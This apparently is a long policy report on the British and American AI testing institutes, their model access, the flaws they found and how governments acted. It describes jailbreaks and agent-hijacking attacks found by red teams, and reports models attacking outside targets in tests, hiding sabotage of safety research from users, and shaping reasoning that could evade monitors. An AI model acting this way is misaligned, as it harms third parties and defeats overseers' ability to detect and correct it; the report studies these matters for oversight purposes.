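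On 22 September Andy Burnham met Trump in New York, during a visit to the United Nations on which he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico had two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. They said the request came from Cairncross's office, which wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

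A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, also anonymously. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied it, and the White House did not comment, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The reported request was for a delay, though some later headlines called it a "ban". A delay could also explain how the institute came to test GPT-6 Astra, if American officials had finished with that model first. But a delay can have the same effect as a ban when testers have only days before a launch. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, but too late to get faults fixed before release. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so the institute could not test it as a customer either.

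On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that Britain had been working with the American government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). He credited talks at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

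Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for 41 days by the time Narayan spoke. Neither government has said when the White House made or withdrew its request, and the 17 days between Politico's report and the Telegraph's do not show how long the restriction lasted.

| What happened | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release | The institute's director, by letter |
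| The White House asked two companies to wait for an American review | Anonymous American and British sources |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Press reports; Anthropic has not explained its decision |
| The White House withdrew the request | Press reports |
| The institute was testing the latest models by 12 October | The AI minister, who named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

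The third row is the most disputed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which draws on the Telegraph's reporting, states that the American request led Anthropic to stop the British tests. Politico wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The request probably was the cause, since Anthropic said it was coordinating access with the government and the White House was reportedly approving Glasswing's members.

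Narayan's announcement also confirmed less than it seemed to. By using the word "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost access. The only model he named came from Google, which was not among the companies the White House had reportedly asked to wait. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The evidence of access is stronger for OpenAI, since the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

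### A government that depends on foreign companies

Britain has no leading AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. When reporters asked Narayan whether the access would last, he answered, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed". He was still confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

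The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* includes several harsher conclusions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, said it was "unserious" for any national AI strategy to rely on the institute for more than two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and wanted governments to make testing mandatory.

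Ministers got the American government to change its mind within weeks, and that reversal in October counts against the bleakest reading of McBride's forecast. But they needed political effort to secure access that the institute had previously arranged directly with the companies, and the next administration official with doubts could take it away again. A British law would help against a reluctant company but much less against an American export order, because a company subject to both would have to break one of them.

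In the longer term, the government wants to depend less on others. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies" and gaining leverage, according to Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security*. Ministers have set aside £1.6 billion for this, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. The money may build useful companies, but it will not produce a rival to Anthropic or OpenAI in the next few years, and the institute needs to test the models people use.

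Britain's best leverage for now is probably its institute's skill. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If American officials shut it out, they lose a second opinion that their own centre would struggle to replace, but this gives Britain leverage only as long as someone in Washington wants that opinion.

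### Does the need for access affect what an institute publishes?

An institute that embarrasses a developer may not get access to that developer's next model. TIME observed in January 2025 that the British institute rarely published its results or revealed whether companies had acted on them. In December 2025 the British government announced that protection against misuse "still varies across companies" (DSIT, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*), but the institute's report did not name the companies with the weakest safeguards.

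The institute was bolder in 2026. In July it published cheating rates for five named models, and in August it described how Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about four weeks after the August report, but it excluded every organisation outside the United States, which a quarrel with one institute would not explain. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan announced that access was safe, the institute published its finding that Mythos 5 had probably reasoned its way into attacking a real target. The timing suggests that the institute was not mainly afraid of losing access.

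Safeguards are the exception. Earlier in 2026 the institute's red team showed New York Times reporters how it got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and the newspaper agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the system. That is sound, because naming the weakest system would tell criminals which one to use. Withholding the name also suits the company, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. The security reason weakens once the developer has fixed the fault or retired the model, as has happened with many of the systems in the 2025 report.

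Computer security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. If the institute and the developers agreed on a similar deadline before each test, the institute would not have to decide whether to name a company while asking that company for access to its next model.

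## Do developers change anything because of the institutes?

Developers fix faults that the institutes report, and the best evidence comes from the developers themselves. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes. Both companies described flaws that government testers had found and company engineers had then fixed, but neither mentioned delaying or cancelling a release.

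The smallest change a developer might make because of an institute is to repair a flaw. It could also redesign a whole safeguard, hold back a release, rewrite its *safety framework* (the policy that sets out which AI abilities require extra protection), or adopt an institute's testing tools. The evidence is strongest for repairs and weakest for held-back releases and rewritten frameworks.

### Repairs

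The American centre's clearest success involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access and kept testing the product after its July 2025 release, when it found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with a *hijacking* attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions.

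The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The case is well documented, though the flaws were in a product people were already using.

The British institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 its testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change the product, fix how it enforced its rules, or retrain its classifiers. One set of faults had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

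OpenAI also reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many alarms, so the company would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. OpenAI had also given the testers help that a real attacker wouldn't have, by switching off account bans and letting them read its safety monitor's reasoning. Without that help, some of the flaws would have been much harder to find, so fixing them was a little less valuable than one might assume from the number of reports.

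The results were less encouraging in spring 2026, when British testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Indian Express probably described the same attack in May, when it reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

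GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing and repair before its general release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours, and that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. Each repair may well have worked, but the institute kept finding new jailbreaks and expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

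Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Transformer noted that neither this card nor the one for GPT-5.6 lists any found by CAISI, the American centre. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because some of its testing is classified and the White House had just stopped it from publishing assessments. But it means the best public evidence of American influence dates from 2025.

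### One redesigned safeguard

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested early versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that spot and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic says it then restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not just that attack.

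A redesign like this can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. But Anthropic gave no before-and-after figures, and it credited "government red-teamers" without saying which institute they came from.

The testers could find such a deep fault because Anthropic gave them extensive access. They received prototypes, documents on known weaknesses, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of protection. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked and could judge from them how close an attempt had come to succeeding. The two sides were in contact every day at critical times.

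Two days of testing before a launch could not produce the same result. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the institute lost the chance to influence the model's safeguards before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out.

OpenAI also made a large change to its safeguards in 2026, when it added classifiers to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. The classifiers monitor a model's internal activity and can pause an answer before the user sees the rest. The British institute was testing the safeguards at the time, but OpenAI does not credit any institute with the idea, so the change is not evidence of British influence.

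### Releases that went ahead

No institute appears to have stopped a release. A company that held back a model after a bad test might never announce it, so such a case could be missing from the public record. But the known releases suggest that a worrying test result is not enough to stop a launch.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although the British testers expected to find more jailbreaks. It reasoned that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that serious harm takes a long chain of steps, any of which the safeguards might interrupt. This is defensible, since a company that waited for a model that couldn't be jailbroken would never release one. It also means that a jailbreak can delay a launch only if the developer has decided beforehand how hard its safeguards must be to break.

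For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. The model often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

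OpenAI published these results on 3 September, the day it released the model. One reason to go ahead was that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so the results may exaggerate what it would do to real targets. Another was that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, Astra attacked outsiders more often in the institute's October investigation, so the rate in the system card was not a worst case.

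Developers and governments restricted some releases in 2026, but there is little sign that an institute's findings were the reason. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its own fears about what the model could do to computer networks, before UK AISI had published any results.

The American government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards.

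GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government slowing a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that the company limited the launch on 26 June at the government's request, and the general release followed 13 days later. Transformer reported that CAISI played only a minor part in this decision and in the order against Anthropic.

### Frameworks and tools

The closest thing to evidence that the institutes have influenced a safety framework is a passage in Anthropic's 2025 account. Anthropic thanked the institutes for their views on how much evidence it needed, how to monitor models in use and how to respond quickly to problems. Their questions also helped it see where its *threat models*, or explanations of how harm might occur, needed more support. But Anthropic did not name any rule it had changed as a result.

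This gap is more significant than a lack of published repairs would be, because companies have good security reasons to keep quiet about repairs. They already publish their frameworks, and crediting an institute with a new rule would reveal nothing to an attacker. The most likely explanation is that frameworks set out when a company must slow down, and companies prefer to decide that themselves.

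There is a little more evidence that developers have taken up the institutes' tools. Inspect is free for any developer to use, but the use of jailbreaks is better documented. In 2025 OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI to measure and improve its monitoring. When it tested GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses had not returned. If these included UK AISI's jailbreaks, the institute's work in 2025 is still protecting users.

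The institute also borrows methods from developers. It adapted a test from an OpenAI paper to find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol could control what it revealed in its written reasoning.

### Developers that take less part

Nearly all of these cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Google gives the British institute access, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Gemini, according to The Indian Express. But when Kanishka Narayan announced in October 2026 that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, he did not describe any changes Google had made.

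Even less evidence exists for xAI and Meta. xAI signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, but that doesn't show that xAI has changed anything because of it. Meta sent representatives to the Bletchley summit, but it was not among the five companies that Financial Express listed in July as working with the American centre. The Network tested one of Meta's Llama models in 2024, which it could do without Meta's help because anyone can download the model.

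The institutes have tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot from the outside. A Chinese company can read the published results and fix the problems they describe. It has little reason to credit an American body for the fixes, particularly one instructed to look for malign foreign influence in the company's products.

Reporting flaws for developers to fix also works badly for open-weight models. OpenAI could protect every user of ChatGPT Agent within a day because the product runs on OpenAI's own computers. A company that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. The institutes therefore need to influence such a model before its release, which is when they have the least contact with the companies that make the leading open-weight models.

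### Who deserves the credit?

The four organisations that reported the successes of 2025 did not do so independently. CAISI wrote that its work had led to "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute did the same on the day the posts appeared.

All four also had something to gain. CAISI had received its new name and instructions only three months earlier and needed to show that it was useful. The companies could show customers that government experts had checked their products, and show politicians that voluntary cooperation worked. These motives don't make the accounts false, and both companies' admissions of embarrassing flaws are reassuring. But such accounts are likely to leave out any reports that a company ignored.

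It is harder to know what the companies would have fixed anyway. OpenAI, for example, fixed a jailbreak in GPT-5.6 without needing an institute. It had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found barely weakened the model, which, with blocking switched off, solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, but after OpenAI made further changes it succeeded on none.

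Yet British testers found working jailbreaks in every round, which suggests that they caught flaws the company's own search had missed. It is less clear whether they caught flaws that other outsiders missed. Four private red teams also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it does not say how many of those flaws the institute had also found.

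For GPT-6 Astra, private testers get most of the credit. The jailbreak testing part of the system card describes work by four private red teams and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and does not mention UK AISI. The private teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Anthropic also makes credit hard to divide, because its page on voluntary commitments lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR together as outside evaluators without separating what each contributed.

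The table sets the main changes beside their other possible causes.

| Change | Institute that the developer credits | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | OpenAI's own testing might have found the flaws later |
| Redesign of Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | CAISI or UK AISI | Anthropic also pays outsiders to report flaws |
| Blocking of cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, 2026 | UK AISI | Four private red teams and OpenAI's automated search |
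| Stricter controls on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | None | The Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's finding that the model might be far more dangerous |

The controls on Astra are probably the most far-reaching change in the table. They include encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop its work, and behavioural tests it had to pass before OpenAI's own employees could use it widely. OpenAI described these and other new protections as a response to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's abilities. That accident seems to have prompted bigger changes at OpenAI than any institute's report.

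Sometimes a company and an institute find the same problem. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its private reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its reasoning this way could hide its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI's own tests, using reasoning of medium length, found 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. The company then promised not to let its ability to monitor models decline further, beyond an unstated limit, unless it has new ways of showing that the models behave well. UK AISI's result makes the problem harder to dismiss, but OpenAI would have known about it anyway.

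Better records could answer much of this question. A developer and an institute could keep a joint log of each flaw, recording who found it first and when, how serious it was, when the company fixed it, and whether the fix withstood another attack. The log would need to include reports that the company rejected. To measure an institute's influence on a release, the company could write down its planned launch date and safeguards before seeing the institute's findings, and later compare them with what it did. An auditor could publish the totals without describing any flaw.

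Developers could also give an institute and a private team the same version of a model and keep them apart. Suppose that the institute finds 12 flaws, the private team finds 20, and 8 are on both lists. The institute has then contributed four that the private team missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. The private team found 8 of the institute's 12, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the flaws, the total is

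20 ÷ (8/12) = 30.

Between them the teams found 24, so about six remain. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

System cards are a poor substitute for such records, since developers choose what goes into them. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers in Norway have begun to compare how open the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are and how far outsiders can verify them. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to run their detailed tests on each other's models, which would make their results easier to compare. Neither comparing cards nor testing each other's models can uncover a report that a company received and left out of its card.

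### Quiet help, or credibility on the cheap?

People who do this work see technical help given privately as the institutes' great strength. Anthropic argued that governments know things about intelligence and cyberattacks that companies do not, and that testers who work on a system for months find more complex faults than they could in a single evaluation. OpenAI also considered ongoing work more valuable than one test before each launch. Much of this depends on trust, because companies are unlikely to share their known weaknesses with someone who might publish them.

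Sceptics think the arrangement benefits the companies. When OpenAI offered the American institute early access to its models, Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, thought that a government "stamp of approval" would help the company win trust. He warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could defeat the institute's purpose. A developer can tell customers that the government has tested its model, and can release the model whatever the test found.

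OpenAI's lobbying in 2026 gives sceptics some support. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of advanced models through a stronger CAISI, within a single national system. A company might well prefer one familiar tester to separate rules in many states. But OpenAI also proposed writing the states' approaches into federal law, so it was not asking only for voluntary testing.

The GPT-5.6 system card includes two unfavorable results from British testers, which would be hard to explain if OpenAI had wanted only a seal of approval. The testers beat OpenAI's safeguards in every round. They also placed the model partway through an act of sabotage against safety research. It continued the sabotage in only about 1% of runs, but in 76% of those it hid this from the user.

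Most people never read a system card, though. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI also published a much shorter summary, its *Safety overview* (2026). The summary cited "internal and external jailbreak testing" as evidence that the model had become more robust, and described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. It admitted that Astra was harder to monitor, but left out the 60 runs in which the model had attacked outside targets. It did not name UK AISI, so OpenAI was hardly using the institute's reputation to promote the model. Sceptics have a better complaint, which is that OpenAI decides which of the institute's findings most readers will see.

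An institute can publish its own results without any new powers. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of them. If it published a short summary, with the dangerous details removed, on the day each model it had tested was launched, developers would no longer control what the public learned about the results.

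## Do governments act on what the institutes tell them?

Britain's prime minister told MPs about the UK institute's warning on self-improving AI the day after its directors wrote to him, but most of what he announced has yet to happen. The American government had gone much further in June 2026, when it forced two of the most capable AI models off the market three days after their release. Its testing centre seems to have had little influence on that decision.

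### How British officials used the evidence

British test results lead to official action most directly through the National Cyber Security Centre. After OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy, the centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The AI Security Institute had also shared work with the centre on using frontier models for cyber defence. This influence is real, but the centre's advice is not binding.

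The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* promised that officials would use the institute's 2025 findings to "inform policy decisions", but it did not specify which decisions.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, MPs asked the government to do more. In a letter of 4 September 2026, published on the UK Parliament website, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. That month Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had the "best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, but this doesn't show that the government acts on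 the institute's findings.

### The letter on self-improving AI

On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which Downing Street published the next day. The letter was mainly about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next, with little or no human involvement. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain".

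They began with how developers already work. In August, Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of AI work every day, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR estimated that this made models improve about twice as fast, according to a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

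Anthropic had not recorded any case of an AI system developing a new model entirely on its own. But the directors thought partial automation was already dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

The most troubling figures in the letter are about how much of AI agents' work people check. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. According to ai-monitor, an automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, and people read only about 50, or one in 2,000.

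AI monitors also make mistakes. When the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning may accept a model's justifications for its violations, a danger the institute's researchers had described in October after studying Mythos 5.

The directors also warned that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The institute's method of testing a model shortly before launch does little about risks that arise while the developer is using it to build the next one. Governments might not see signs of recursive self-improvement until it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

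The letter included good reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from the developers, and any reported share of "research tasks" depends on how the company counts them. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic, using different measures, both reported a steep rise within months. There is better evidence that checking is weak, because the institute produced some of it.

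### What Burnham announced

On 30 November Burnham presented the directors' conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, these are:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
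- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three guardrails closely match the letter's concerns about oversight, secrecy and companies that set their own limits, so the institute seems to have shaped what Burnham asked for as well as his decision to speak. But the guardrails are still only principles, and a developer could endorse all four without changing anything.

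Burnham wants to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that this was too long to wait, so the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The standards will be voluntary for companies and will cover monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management.

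Other measures had different causes. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences because a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline in the week before he spoke. 10 Downing Street also cited £500 million from the Budget for testing AI and strengthening cyber defences, but ministers had committed that money before they received the letter.

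### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these "is informed" letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a general rule.

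The letter gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export rules lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence.

Both grounds were open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export unless the underlying technology or source code was transferred. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied to foreigners from any country. An Anthropic customer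 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick exempted selected partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June and withdrew the whole requirement four days later. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The department kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

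Officials and journalists disagree about how much CAISI's tests mattered. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the departments that normally review export licences did not have to approve the letter.

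Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic shut it off, but that the tests had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, apparently mattered less. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to restore access.

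Transformer's account is more convincing because the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers about a jailbreak, and Kessler cited no specific CAISI result. CAISI may still have supplied a technical assessment that officials used to support a decision they had reached for other reasons.

A public assessment would also have helped settle whether the order was justified. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. But the White House had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments.

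### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. The government did not use an export order against OpenAI.

Trump's executive order of 2 June had asked for voluntary cooperation of this kind, but agencies had not yet worked out the details. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. CAISI again played only a minor part, and it has published no assessment explaining why the delay began or ended.

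The table separates what each government has done from what it has only announced, as of 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Link to the institute's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK: advice to organisations to revisit their cyber risks | Carried out | Direct, after the Zero Energy tests |
| UK: AI Cabinet committee | Announced on 30 November | Strong; Burnham cited the letter |
| UK: standards for developers | Promised before the G20 meets in Miami | Strong; the institute is writing them |
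| UK: Manchester Compact | Sought by November 2027 | Strong; the guardrails reflect the letter |
| US: export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | In force from 12 to 30 June, then withdrawn | Disputed |
| US: limited release of GPT-5.6 | Carried out from 26 June to 9 July | Minor, according to Transformer |

### Place, money or demand?

Britain's institute is much closer to the head of government. It has been in the Cabinet Office since July, and Jade Leung advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, while she was still its chief technology officer. CAISI was several layers down in the Commerce Department and had little influence there, even though Commerce was the department that issued the order against Anthropic.

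A good position in government was not enough in Britain either. In May, Leung told reporters that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology was moving compared with governments (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The institute had been in the Cabinet Office for four months before Burnham took up its warning. The American centre will provide another test, because its senior staff now answer to the White House. If closeness to power is what gets governments to act, its findings should now carry more weight.

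Funding explains the quality of the institutes' advice better than it explains whether governments acted on it. The British institute has several times the budget and staff of the American centre, CAISI, and could draw on three years of research for its letter. With more money, CAISI could have tested the Anthropic models more thoroughly. But it had already tested at least one of them, and the people making the decision seem to have taken little notice.

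Political demand fits the timing best. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd thought it took both the DWP attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute's place in government had not changed since July, but the prime minister now needed an answer on AI.

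US officials also wanted action in June, but they needed CAISI's advice less because they could turn to the NSA or to executives with access to the White House. British ministers have no leading domestic developer to consult and fewer other sources of expert advice, so their institute is harder to ignore.

Evidence from two countries in one year is not enough to show whether governments act on what the institutes tell them, particularly since Burnham has so far given up little by making his announcements. A harder test would be whether he followed advice that risked American investment or Britain's access to new models.

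### The International AI Safety Report

Most governments have no institute that could write such a letter. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is meant to give them a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI has provided its secretariat. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit.

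The International AI Safety Report summarises research and does not recommend policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence, but it also makes the report's influence hard to trace. In the clearest example, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the report in February 2025 when he kept loss of control within the British institute's remit. This is weak evidence that the report influences other governments, because Britain helped to set it up and runs its secretariat.

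A yearly report is also slow for this subject. Around the time the second edition came out, the institute sharply cut its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double. Other countries could get new findings sooner if the institute shares its expertise with them, as Burnham has offered.

The G20 would add a channel to China, which is a G20 member but not part of the institutes' network. It would also require the agreement of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Kessler expects more American rules on releasing frontier models. But when a Republican congressman pressed him on his bureau's policies in July, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

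## Should the institutes, or a separate regulator, have legal powers?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand information about an AI model and fine a developer that refuses to provide it. Britain and the United States still rely on voluntary testing. By early December, though, a committee of British MPs had called for a regulator, and members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the American government block dangerous models. Six companies had also promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

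### Four options

Governments can keep testing voluntary, give the institute a legal right to access models, create a separate regulator that acts on the institute's evidence, or require developers to hire private auditors. Most current proposals combine at least two of these.

The best argument for voluntary testing is that developers give testers material that lawmakers would not think to ask for. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave government testers prototypes and documents on known weaknesses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that making UK AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

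But a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI cannot make a company reduce a risk. Competition makes this worse. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, argued in October that companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that don't, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A law would put the same burden on all of them.

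A legal right of access would prevent a developer from refusing outright, and Parliament could grant it before anyone had defined what makes a model safe. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access. The main objection is that a resentful company could supply only the public version, just before launch. To prevent this, the law would have to guarantee testers enough time, a version without safeguards and some technical information, and companies could dispute each of these in court.

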